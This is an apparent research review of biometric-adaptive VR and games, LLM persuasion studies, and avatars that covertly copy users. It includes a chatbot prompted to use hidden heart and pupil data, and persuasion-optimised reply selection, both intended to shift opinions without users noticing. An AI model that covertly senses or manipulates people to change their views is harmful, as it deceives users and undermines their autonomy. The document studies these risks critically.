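*Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) gives the fullest account of the experiment. The researchers recruited 22 people aged 18 to 35 and excluded anyone with a phobia of spiders, because none of them was a qualified therapist. Each volunteer wore a VR headset and kept still. After the calm landscape, volunteers spent 280 seconds with a spider that began with every attribute at its lowest value, rested, and then spent another 280 seconds with a second spider. The target was 3 for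 the first half of each session and 7 for the second. Volunteers also rated their own distress from 0 to 100 throughout.

The learning program controlled one of the two spiders and a rules-based program controlled the other. Half the volunteers started with each program. The researchers adapted the rules from *Personalized Virtual Reality Human-Computer Interaction for Psychiatric and Neurological Illnesses* (Kritikos, Alevizopoulos and Koutsouris, 2021). The rules-based program works out how far the volunteer is from the target, looks up the right value for each attribute in a fixed list, and changes one attribute, chosen at random from those that need changing. It reads the same sensor as the learning program but uses the same list for everyone.

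| Result | Learning program | Rules-based program | Significant difference between programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers whose skin conductance rose significantly at the higher target | 100% | 72% | Yes |
| Volunteers whose reported distress rose significantly at the higher target | 86% | 72% | No |
| Skin-conductance error, target 3 | 3.31 | 2.63 | No |
| Skin-conductance error, target 7 | 6.82 | 22.34 | Yes |
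| Reported-distress error, target 7 (taken as 70 out of 100) | 891 | 1,538 | Yes |

The errors are averages of squared distances from the target, so their square roots are easier to interpret. At the high target, the learning program typically missed by about 2.6 points on the ten-point scale, compared with about 4.7 for the rules-based program. The learning program was still not very close to the target, as the average level in that half of the session rose from about 4 to 6. The gap between the programs was smaller in the volunteers' own ratings, with typical misses of about 30 and 39 points out of 100. Afterwards, 19 of the 22 volunteers said the learning program's spider was more stressful.

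The experiment gives good evidence that the loop could raise arousal, reasonable evidence that the volunteers felt it, and weaker evidence that the program succeeded by learning about each person. In 280 seconds, a program that changes the spider every 20 seconds can show only 14 spiders. Each of the 486 possible spiders has its own row in the table, so what the program learns about making a grey spider move does not apply to a red one. A program that began with an empty table would choose with almost no information for most of the session. In their 2021 simulation, Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues tested the same algorithm on 100 artificial people, each represented by a formula that converted a spider's attributes into stress. Starting from the mildest spider, the algorithm needed about 30 spiders on average to reach a high target, and that average excludes the runs that failed.

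The published rules may be another reason for the gap. They use the current level minus the target, divided by ten, which cannot fall below −0.7 when the target is 7. They call for a jumping or very close spider only below −0.7, and a large or black one only below −0.8, so as written, the rules-based program could never have selected any of these at the high target. An example in the same paper shows it producing a jumping spider, so the real program may have been less restricted. If it was not, the learning program did better partly because it could choose more frightening spiders.

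Both programs used the sensor, so comparing them cannot show what the sensor contributed. An experimenter could test this by showing each volunteer a replay of the spiders that the program had chosen for somebody else. The earlier experiment by Kritikos and colleagues comes closer to this test. They divided 36 people with diagnosed spider phobia into two groups, one facing spiders that responded to skin conductance and the other a pre-recorded scene. The adaptive version kept people within the chosen range of anxiety for about twice as long. This is better evidence that sensing helps, though the two scenes may have differed in how frightening they were overall.

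The volunteers in the 2024 account knew they were being measured. They had signed a consent form, could feel the sensor on their palm, and could always see a scale for rating their distress. The results do not show how the loop would affect someone who did not know about the measurement. Secrecy could make the loop more effective, since a person who knows that sweating changes the spider may try to stay calm. It could also make the loop less effective, because it would mean removing the constant questions about distress, which may themselves keep people anxious.

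### Different people, different spiders

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues tested whether one spider frightened everybody equally, in which case a designer could find it once and do without the sensor. They identified the spider present at each volunteer's highest skin-conductance level and grouped the results by similarity between spiders. This produced eight groups, none with more than four people. Four volunteers reacted most to small, hairless, red spiders that jumped and moved a great deal at middle distance. Another four reacted most to large, hairy, grey spiders that jumped very close but otherwise moved little. This second group reached an average peak of 8.25 with their own kind of spider and 5.5 with the first kind.

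Part of that pattern follows from the method. Volunteers were grouped by the spider that produced their highest reading, so their readings for that spider are bound to look high. A peak could also reflect timing, since a volunteer might have been growing more tense anyway when a particular spider appeared. Showing people the same spiders on another day would help establish whether the differences between them are stable. The general idea is still plausible, because the 2019 survey behind the six attributes found that people with a fear of spiders differ in what frightens them.

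The typical spider jumps in six of the eight groups, which together contain 19 of the 22 volunteers. A designer with no data about an individual could therefore make the spider jump and expect a strong reaction from most people. Personal data would help with finer choices, such as whether to emphasize hair or size for a particular person.

### Why the program needs no name for the emotion

The learning program received a number that the researchers called "anxiety", a target and the spider's current attributes, but it did not identify fear. When Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues questioned the volunteers afterwards, 17 of the 22 called the program's spider the more exciting one, nearly as many as called it the more stressful. Skin conductance does not distinguish excitement from stress, so the program would have received the same reward whether a volunteer enjoyed the fright or hated it.

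The controller can work without a correct label as long as adding movement reliably raises the reading and removing movement lowers it.

The signal can also rise for reasons unrelated to the spider. If a door slams just after the program has added hair to the spider, and the volunteer's skin conductance jumps, the program would treat the jump as an effect of the hair. Such accidents would tend to cancel out over hundreds of changes, because they happen regardless of what the program has changed, but they may not cancel out over 14.

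A steady drift in the reading causes a different error. If the headset is warm and the volunteer slowly begins to sweat, the reading may reach 7 while the spider is still mild. The program then receives its full reward and leaves the spider as it is, so the volunteer is less frightened than the therapist intended.

A reading that is too low is more dangerous. For example, a hypothetical volunteer's skin conductance might be 2 microsiemens at rest and never exceed 10, however frightened they are. Because the scale sets everyone's maximum at 20, this person could never score above 4.4. With a target of 7, the program would keep searching for more frightening spiders, and the automatic stop at level 10 would never trigger. The researchers could have measured each volunteer's real maximum by startling them, but chose not to cause the extra distress.

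Repetition does not help if the program's own action raises the signal through something other than fear. A spider that leaps at someone may make them flinch, and movement can disturb the reading. Because the spider causes the flinch, more trials would reinforce a tactic that raises the signal through movement as much as through fear. This is one reason the volunteers had to keep still, which players of an ordinary game would not do.

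The algorithm can control a biometric signal that responds to changes in the spider, but whether it also controls fear depends on how closely the signal tracks fear. A loose link could be enough for a horror game whose maker wants arousal of any kind, but therapy needs a closer one because a patient who is amused by the spider is not confronting the phobia.

*Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dance exercise game that estimates the player's emotion from a camera and a wrist-worn heart sensor. It runs on an ordinary screen instead of a headset. The recognition software assigns probabilities to seven emotions, from happiness to disgust, and agreed with human experts on 81 per cent of test images. The difficulty controller discards much of this detail by reducing the probabilities to a single score. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight,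 such as +1.0 for happiness, −0.8 for fear and −0.9 for anger, and adds up the results. A total of −0.3 or less counts as negative, +0.3 or more as positive, and anything in between as neutral.

In an invented example, the software assigns a frustrated player probabilities of 50 per cent for anger, 30 per cent for fear and 20 per cent for neutral, which gives a score of −0.69. If it mistakenly swaps the figures for anger and fear, the score is −0.67. Both scores count as negative, so the game responds in the same way.

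A controller needs to distinguish between emotions only when they call for different actions. Frustration and boredom are both negative, but a frustrated player needs an easier game and a bored player needs a harder one. The controller in this design cannot tell them apart by emotion, so it also takes into account how well the player is dancing. It makes the game easier for an unhappy player who is dancing badly and leaves it unchanged for one who is dancing well.

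Dancing raises the heart rate, so Zhao and colleagues gave the heart data less weight when the player was moving vigorously. They report that a few players with unusually high heart rates could still trigger false alarms.

### What adaptation has achieved in therapy and games

Most XR systems that respond to the body follow rules that a person wrote in advance, so programs that learn, like the one behind the spider, are unusual. Lin and colleagues reviewed 82 XR systems and classify 30 as intended to regulate or induce emotions and 20 as intended to adapt a task or environment to the user's state. In 77 of the 82, a given reading always produced the same kind of display. They count only four systems that used AI, all published within the previous two years, although they describe a few others as AI-driven. The four used AI mainly for characters that respond to the user's state and for generating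 scenery.

The case for VR therapy is much stronger than the case for adding a learning algorithm. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues cite an early controlled trial in which 83 per cent of people treated for spider phobia in VR improved significantly, compared with nobody on the waiting list. Two later trials compared VR with exposure to real spiders and found significant improvement in both groups. VR also lets a therapist produce a spider of any size on demand and remove it at once. Although the technique deliberately frightens people, it offers a substantial benefit to somebody who avoids cellars, gardens and holidays because of spiders.

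Most of those treatments took patients through scenes designers had arranged in advance, so they worked without a closed loop. Adaptation might speed up treatment or save the therapist from having to choose spiders, but neither spider experiment established that it helps people recover. Kritikos and colleagues measured how long people with the phobia stayed within a chosen range of anxiety during one session. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues used only one bodily signal, and their 22 volunteers did not have a phobia. People with one might react more strongly, giving the program a clearer signal, or might look away from the spider, making the signal worse. The researchers also warn that automatic adaptation could cause unintended distress or even retraumatise patients. They plan to work with therapists before attempting clinical trials.

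Players reported a better experience when the exercise game adapted to them. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 20 healthy adults to the adaptive game or to a version with fixed difficulty. After one session, the adaptive group reported more positive feelings (34.6 against 28.5 on a standard questionnaire) and fewer negative ones (14.3 against 21.7). All ten people in the adaptive group played for the full 15 minutes, while the fixed-difficulty group averaged 13.5. The adaptive group also performed 82.5 per cent of the movements correctly, compared with 74.8 per cent, but the game scored the movements and could relax its standards for the adaptive group, so this may not mean that they danced better.

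These results cannot show that reading emotions helped, because the adaptive game responded to both players' performance and their emotions, while the other version responded to neither. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a study by Darzi and Novak that found no significant difference between adapting a game to players' emotions and adapting it to their performance. To isolate the effect of the emotional data, they would need a third group whose game adjusted only to how well players danced.

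The controller also adjusted the game in steps that its designers meant to be too small for players to perceive. Most of the adaptive group still said in interviews that the game had eased off when they became tired or frustrated, so players can evidently notice the overall effect of such steps. These players had agreed to the measurement and liked the result.

Adaptation can also spoil a game. In *Mood changes based on real-time biometric measurements have an impact*, Polman (2021) describes trying to improve a VR game by changing its mood in response to players' bodies. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric feedback in VR game doesn’t improve fun in small research sample*, 34 people walked through a virtual corn maze. For one group, the weather followed a fixed sequence. The others wore a wristband that measured arousal. As a player's arousal rose, the sunny sky darkened, rain began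 and eventually a storm broke, unless the player calmed down.

Players of the fixed version felt 15.4 per cent better afterwards, while those of the adaptive version felt 3.7 per cent worse. The adaptive group was 3.6 per cent more absorbed but 37.1 per cent more distracted, and was less likely to recommend the game. With so few players, the size of these differences is uncertain, but they don't support the idea that adapting a game to players' biometric data makes it more enjoyable.

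One explanation is the design of the loop. The spider program had a target, so it was meant to ease off when arousal went too high. The maze had no target. A tense player got worse weather, which could make them more tense and the weather worse still. The missing emotion label may also have mattered. Biometric Update notes that it is unclear whether the game distinguished anxiety from positive emotions. If it did not, a player thrilled to have found the way out would have brought on the same storm as one who was lost.

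## A chatbot that argued using hidden heart and eye data

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closer than the spider experiment to the situation that worries Rosenberg. They put people in a VR headset and had a chatbot argue against opinions each person held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received live data about the person's heart and pupils, and for the first half of the session the participants did not know that it could. In the spider experiment, the volunteers knew a sensor was measuring them, and the program was trying to frighten them rather than change their opinions.

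### What the headset sent and what the prompt asked for

The headset was HP's Reverb G2 Omnicept Edition, which has an optical heart-rate sensor in its visor and cameras that measure the width of each pupil 120 times a second. Because the sensors are built in, participants wore the same equipment whether or not the data reached the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI model that is trained on text and can hold a conversation and write arguments.

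At each turn, the system recorded the participant's heart rate and the diameter of each pupil from when the chatbot's message appeared until the participant submitted a reply. It then calculated the standard deviation of each, a measure of how widely the readings spread around their average, and passed these figures to the model with the participant's resting averages.

That is not much information. The headset reported heart rate only once a second, and participants had 50 seconds to reply, so each turn produced at most a few dozen heart readings. A standard deviation also doesn't show whether heart rate rose or fell, since a pulse that climbs steadily from 70 to 80 beats per minute has the same standard deviation as one that falls from 80 to 70. Wei and colleagues do not mention sending a current average that the model could have compared with the resting one. They treat the figures as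 ambiguous hints, not as measurements of emotion.

The researchers instructed the model to argue the opposite side from the participant, in at most two sentences at a time. With sensing on, they also instructed it to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply, all without mentioning the signals. With sensing off, they removed the readings and these extra instructions.

Unlike the spider program, the chatbot had no target reading and received no reward. It got new heart and eye data after every message, so it could in principle respond to the effect of what it had just said, but it did not learn by trial and error which tactics worked on which people.

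### Twenty-four people and four conversations each

Wei and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university. Seventeen spoke to the chatbot in Mandarin and seven in English. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media from 1 to 7, and each chose four topics on which they held a clear position. Each conversation lasted six to eight minutes in a plain virtual space with no visible character. After each one, participants rated the statement again and scored the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

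Each participant had four conversations with the chatbot. Sensing was on in one of the first two and one of the last two, in an order that varied between participants. The experimenter did not disclose the sensing until just before the third conversation, when participants were told that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The later conversation with sensing off let the researchers see how people respond when they only believe that a chatbot is sensing them.

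Before disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 with sensing on and 2.33 with sensing off. The difference was 1.42 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.66 to 2.17. Adjusting for which version people met first reduced the difference only slightly, to 1.34. Even with sensing on, the average was slightly below 4, the middle of the scale.

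Participants could rate the chatbot highly without changing their minds. One thought its points were valid but said a very strong prior opinion had kept them from shifting their view. Wei and colleagues therefore also compared people's agreement before and after each conversation, excluding three in which the participant started at the neutral midpoint, which has no opposite side. Across the whole session, attitudes moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing on than with it off (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

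| Change in attitude | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the chatbot's position | 25 | 12 |
| None | 16 | 28 |
| Away from the chatbot's position | 6 | 6 |
| Total conversations | 47 | 46 |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. With sensing on, the odds of moving toward the chatbot were 25 to 22, or 1.14. With sensing off, they were 12 to 34, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.22. Wei and colleagues estimated a ratio of 3.20, with an interval of 1.50 to 6.80, using a statistical model that accounts for each person having several conversations.

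The odds ratio of three reflects a rough doubling, not a tripling, in the share of conversations that ended closer to the chatbot's view, from 26 to 53 per cent. The number that ended further away was the same in both conditions, which suggests that sensing mainly affected people who would otherwise have kept their original view. A shift of a single point counted, and the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation but did not check whether it lasted until the next day.

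### Readings or instructions

One version of the chatbot received both the heart and eye readings and extra instructions, while the other received neither. The instructions might have changed the arguments even if the readings had been meaningless. For example, a model told to choose a tone for its opponent may choose a firmer one, which may persuade people regardless of their readings.

Wei and colleagues had tested the two ingredients separately in a pilot study. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with a raised heart rate and an emotion the person had reported. The model answered each remark under four conditions. Four specialists in human-computer interaction, who did not know which condition they were reading, judged whether each answer adapted to the person's emotion, giving 252 judgements per condition.

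| What the model received | Judgements that the answer adapted to emotion | Did the researchers test its effect on opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| Real readings and instructions | 251 (99.6%) | Yes |
| Instructions only | 38 (15.1%) | No |
| Real readings only | 7 (2.8%) | No |
| Neither | 18 (7.1%) | Yes |
| False readings and instructions | Not tested | No |

The pilot makes the simplest version of the objection less plausible. If the instructions alone had been enough to produce visibly emotional adaptation, the judges should have found it in far more than 15 per cent of cases. The readings alone produced even less of it, presumably because the model was given no explanation of the numbers.

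But the judges assessed whether the answers showed signs of emotional adaptation, not whether they would change anyone's mind. Their verdicts also do not show that the model needed the person's real readings. It was instructed to infer a state from the figures, and it might have done so just as readily from someone else's. The pilot also used only remarks made when heart rate was raised, whereas many turns in a real conversation involve little physical response.

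The experiment lacked a control in which the chatbot had the same instructions but false readings. The researchers could have replayed heart and pupil data from another participant's conversation, which would have looked realistic but had no connection to the person in the headset. If the chatbot had persuaded people equally well with this data, the true readings would have contributed nothing. If it had done worse, the true readings might have helped, or replies tuned to the wrong state might have put people off. To distinguish these effects, the researchers would have needed a third version with the same instructions but no readings.

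The dialogue logs are another reason to suspect the instructions. With sensing on, an average of 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent with sensing off. Conversations with sensing on were also 0.77 turns shorter on average, though the length of the replies did not differ reliably. In one conversation with sensing on, the chatbot stated outright that relying on AI tools weakens students' independent learning, while in one with sensing off, it made its whole case for AI-generated art in two rhetorical questions. Some conversations in both conditions did not fit this pattern, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether the change of style explains the higher ratings. If it does, an operator could get the same result without any sensors by telling a chatbot to ask fewer questions.

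Whether the sensor data or the prompt made the chatbot persuasive matters a great deal for Rosenberg's argument about biometric data, though it may not matter to the person being persuaded. It also matters for regulation, because cutting off the sensor data would achieve little if the prompt was responsible.

### The drop after disclosure

The advantage of sensing in the persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points in the first half of the session to 0.33 in the second, and the interval for the second figure (−0.11 to 0.78) includes zero. Average ratings, adjusted for sensing, also fell, from 2.84 and 3.24 in the first two conversations to 1.96 and 2.12 in the last two.

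Wei and colleagues do not attribute the fall in the chatbot's ratings to people learning what it was doing. The fall was sudden, which fits that explanation better than gradual boredom. But disclosure always came at the halfway point, because people can't forget what they have been told, so anything else that changed at that point could have produced the same pattern. People might, for instance, have had less patience for a third argument after the break. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require telling one group from the start and leaving another uninformed throughout.

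The gap may also have narrowed because average ratings were close to 2 on a scale that starts at 1, which left little room for one version of the chatbot to score much worse than the other.

The researchers found no evidence that sensing moved opinions less after disclosure than before it. If that is right, telling people about the sensors made them think less of the chatbot without protecting them from its influence, which would be a serious problem for any law that relies on notices. But the evidence is weak, because each half of the session contained only about 23 conversations of each kind, few enough to hide a large difference. The 0.57-point figure also combines both halves, so it is not an estimate of the effect of hidden sensing alone.

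Even when participants knew the chatbot was using their heart and eye data, they could not easily have defended themselves. One said of the chatbot's use of the data, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Wei and colleagues recommend making this kind of adaptation visible as it happens and letting users turn it off.

All of these results come from only 24 people, so even the clearest effect could be anywhere from two-thirds of a point to more than two points. Each conversation was about a different topic, so some of the differences may come from the topics, although adjusting for how strongly people felt at the start barely changed the attitude result. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and later models are far more capable. A newer model might use the readings better, or argue so well without them that they would add little.

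### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Other experiments have shown that chatbots persuade, but not that tailoring makes them much more persuasive, which makes Wei and colleagues' result harder to accept. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), people changed 19 per cent of their yes-or-no answers on policy questions after chatting with a bot based on GPT-4, and 24 per cent after chatting with another person, a difference that was not significant. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), more recent systems were reliably more persuasive than people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

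It is less clear whether knowing about the listener helps. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81 per cent higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. GPT-4 without the facts had 22 per cent higher odds, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. The facts did not detectably help human opponents.

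The 81 per cent figure compares an AI that had personal data with a human who didn't, so it mixes the benefit of the data with the benefit of using GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of the data. The original article said that GPT-4 did much better with the data, but the researchers withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) after finding a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, but the interval runs from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent, so the result is compatible with both a large benefit and none.

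Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the personal facts or the instruction to use them caused it, a problem that also affects Wei and colleagues' experiment. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the facts together with an instruction to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent, but they did not test the same instruction with somebody else's facts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of tailoring much more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, and recorded agreement on a scale of 0 to 100. They personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they put the person's starting opinion and reasons for it into the prompt. For the other two, they trained models on such data and nine demographic and political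 details, either to write tailored replies or to pick the most promising reply from several.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added a full point. Other changes had larger effects. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and an instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The 2026 contest with human experts is consistent with this, as coached experts could tie with an AI once the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths.

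These results are consistent with those of Salvi and colleagues, whose interval is wide enough to include a small benefit. The experiments also differed in how much the chatbot could write, which may matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, and Wei and colleagues set a similar limit. A chatbot that can't present many facts has to rely more on choosing the right argument or tone, so tailoring may matter more in short exchanges. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would be relevant to smart glasses, where an assistant would probably speak briefly.

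Earlier studies disagreed on whether personalized messages are more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for political messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals, though in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they stressed that better models or methods might yield one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

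The results from 2026 suggest that tailoring sometimes helps a little. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot. Giving the chatbot only a person's demographics, or only their view of how risky the food was, made no significant difference. Giving it both made a significant difference, but mainly for people who already viewed the risks favourably.

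*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) included the kind of control that Wei and colleagues lacked. Participants divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading an appeal for each. Some appeals were matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were matched to a different sort of person. A religious conservative, for example, might read a post aimed at young, secular liberals. In the first of two studies, the matched appeals raised no more than the generic ones, and the mismatched ones raised less. Comparing only matched and mismatched appeals would therefore have wrongly suggested that personalisation increased donations.

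In the second study, matched appeals attracted 13.7 per cent of the bonus, generic ones 11.1 per cent and mismatched ones 11.0 per cent, so personalisation did help. Caffier and colleagues had reused the AI-written appeals from the first study, so the new result must have come from the new human-written appeals, the new readers or chance.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can be more persuasive if it learns about a person during the conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), opinions moved somewhat further in conversations where the model asked questions to personalise its case, and in those where it tailored its messages. The association was several times stronger for calls to action. These are only correlations, and people who are already being persuaded may tell a chatbot more that it can use. They are still a reason not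 to assume that asking fewer questions always makes a chatbot more persuasive, since questions that draw out someone's worries serve a different purpose from rhetorical ones.

### Why readings from the body might work differently

A demographic profile helps a persuader only if people of different ages or politics respond to different arguments, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether they do. Biometric readings don't depend on that assumption. They change from one message to the next, so they might show that a particular person reacted to a point about cost and ignored one about fairness. The small effects of profiles therefore do not prove that momentary readings would also have small effects.

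A chatbot might also learn things from the readings that it would not learn from the conversation. People reveal a lot about themselves in what they say, which may be one reason why adding their age and education to the prompt achieves so little. They are less likely to say that they are getting bored or that a point has unsettled them.

However, a momentary reading is easy to misinterpret. Pupils that vary widely in size could mean that someone is interested, annoyed or working out a rebuttal, and a persuader would want to press on in the first case, back off in the second and change the subject in the third. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *MEM-STRESS* that the body's stress response corresponds only weakly to the stress people feel. The body can therefore supply information that people would not report, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to their feelings.

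Shimgekar and colleagues tested a chatbot that openly used body data to benefit the user, whereas Wei and colleagues had used such data covertly. Sixty adults talked to a chatbot about managing stress for four weeks. Half wore a smart ring, and their chatbot could use its records of sleep, heart activity and movement. The other half had a chatbot that remembered only earlier conversations. The chatbot's personalisation was praised by 44 per cent of those with the ring and 14 per cent of those without. Reported stress fell by 14.2 per cent in the ring group and 3.6 per cent in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant and people were not randomly assigned to the groups. As in the VR experiment, there is stronger evidence that body data changed how people judged the chatbot than that it changed the outcome.

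Their system also prepared the data more carefully, because language models handle raw numbers poorly. It compared each day's figures with the wearer's own average and turned the differences into plain sentences before passing them to the chatbot. Daily summaries are too slow for a seven-minute argument, but a headset could describe each turn in the same way. A statement that someone's pulse has just risen well above its usual level might be more useful to a model than a standard deviation.

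Timing is a further difficulty. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message in a debate with an LLM. About half barely changed their opinions. The rest shifted substantially in the early turns, then drifted partway back. A system that has to learn how a person's body reacts would have the least data when that person is easiest to persuade, unless it had kept records from earlier conversations. It might be more useful later, if it could detect that someone was starting to drift back.

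A more powerful design would train the system on how far its replies shift people's opinions, instead of asking it to guess at their states. Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues did this with text in 2025. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, and had the chatbot choose the best of at least 12 candidates. For the open-source models they tested, this added 2.3 points of persuasion, about five times as much as personalisation did. Adding pulse and pupil data would show whether those signals help predict a change of opinion better than text alone. This would require body data from thousands of conversations, which a headset maker could gather far more easily than a university laboratory.

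## Virtual characters that copy the user or borrow a trusted identity

The chatbot that Wei and colleagues tested had no face or body. An embodied agent, an AI-driven character with a visible face or body, lets an operator adjust more than words. It can copy the user's movements or take on the face of someone the user trusts. The head tracking in any VR headset can supply the live sensor data needed to copy movements, while a photograph may be enough to copy a face.

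### Copying a listener's head movements

People in conversation often copy each other's postures and gestures without noticing. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect, and earlier experiments had found that people think more highly of someone who subtly mimics them. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) tested whether mimicry by software has the same effect. Participants in VR headsets listened to a virtual agent argue a case. For some, the agent repeated their own head movements after a four-second delay, and for the others it replayed a different participant's. Those whose own movements were copied found the agent more persuasive and rated its traits more favourably.

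Both groups watched a head that moved like a real person's, so natural movement alone cannot explain the difference. Wei and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of control. One remaining explanation is that people may warm to any character that reacts to them, whether or not it copies them.

The agent's program applied the same delay to every movement it copied, without inferring an emotion, pursuing a target or checking whether the copying worked. So although it sensed the user and adapted to them, it did not run a closed loop like the one that controlled the spider.

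Copying may have worked partly by holding people's attention. According to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), listeners whom the agent copied generally kept it in view, while some of the others turned their heads away. But they may have turned away because they already found the agent less appealing.

Few participants noticed the copying. According to the British Psychological Society, 69 students took part, and the speech was about campus security and lasted 195 seconds. The society also reports that the researchers excluded eight people who noticed the copying, so the main result describes only people who did not notice it.

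A follow-up study, *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), tested whether people in pairs could tell their partner from a computer using a single kind of movement. When the computer copied their own movements, they did worse than chance, as they tended to mistake the copy for the other person.

### Why later results are mixed

Two VR experiments published in 2016 tested whether copying a person's movements builds rapport and trust. In both, participants and an avatar took turns describing photographs. Some avatars copied the participant's head and torso movements, while others moved naturally without copying.

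The first experiment compared delays of one and three seconds. Eleven of the 36 people in the one-second group noticed the copying, compared with one of the 26 in the three-second group. The researchers excluded these 12 people. The remaining 50 felt slightly more rapport with the copying avatar, though the evidence for this was weak. They did not trust it more or feel more similar to it.

For the second experiment, the researchers registered their methods and analysis in advance and used only the three-second delay. They tested 40 people, enough to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one on rapport. They found no significant effect of copying on liking, rapport or trust. When avatars offered directions in a virtual maze, participants did not follow a copying avatar's advice significantly more often.

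These experiments weaken the claim that copying generally makes people like and trust a character. Copying made no clear difference in the maze, the test closest to a decision made on a character's advice. The experiments do not refute the 2005 result, however, because they used a two-way task instead of a speech and did not measure how persuasive an argument was.

The direction of the copying may matter too. When a user tilts her head to her left, a character facing her can tilt towards the same side of the room, as a mirror image would. Or it can tilt to its own left, towards the opposite side of the room, which is called anatomical copying. In a 2020 experiment, 117 Dutch speakers talked for 10 to 15 minutes with a virtual man who asked about groceries. He either copied their head movements after two seconds, in mirror image or anatomically, or replayed a previous participant's movements.

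People rated the man significantly lower when he copied them anatomically than when he did not copy them. Mirror-image copying scored higher than anatomical copying. It also scored a little higher than no copying, but in the planned analysis that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.20). Some analyses that the researchers added after seeing the data were more favourable, but these are weaker evidence. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that anatomical copying lowers ratings than that mirror-image copying raises them. It also counts against the idea that people warm to any character that reacts to them, since the anatomical version reacted to every movement and people liked it less.

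In a second experiment in *Detecting digital chameleons*, people were more likely to notice the copying when an agent mirrored their head movements than when it copied them anatomically or turned its head on a different axis. A designer who wants to hide the copying may therefore have to choose between the mirroring that people prefer and a kind of copying they are less likely to notice. This may matter little in practice, because nobody in the 2020 experiment reported noticing the copying.

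### An AI counsellor that copied smiles, tilts and posture

The characters in those experiments could not understand what people said to them. *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual counsellor to test how much copying adds when a character can also respond to the user's words. A large language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the counsellor's replies from a transcript of the conversation. Separate software used sensor data from a Meta Quest Pro to move the counsellor's face and body, so the language model received no data about the user's face or posture.

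| User's behaviour | What the headset measured | When the counsellor copied it | Built-in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Pull at the corners of the mouth, averaged over both sides | Score above 0.05 | 30 consecutive frames |
| Lowered brow | Lowering of the eyebrows, averaged over both sides | Score above 0.20, if the user was not smiling | 30 consecutive frames |
| Head tilt | Sideways tilt from a starting position | More than 10 degrees | One second |
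| Slouch | Height of the headset compared with the start | Below a preset level | 30 consecutive frames |

If a user tilted their head 20 degrees to the left, the counsellor waited a second and then gradually tilted its own head 20 degrees to its right, in mirror image. It never tilted more than 30 degrees. The wait stopped the counsellor from reacting to brief movements, such as the mouth shapes people make when they talk. In testing, the full delay before it copied a behaviour was two to four seconds, similar to the delays in earlier experiments.

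This method doesn't need to estimate what the user feels, so the counsellor copied a lowered brow whether the user was upset or concentrating. The copying was also fairly crude, because the counsellor sorted every face into smiling, brow-lowering or neutral, so it gave the same response to a faint smile as to a broad one.

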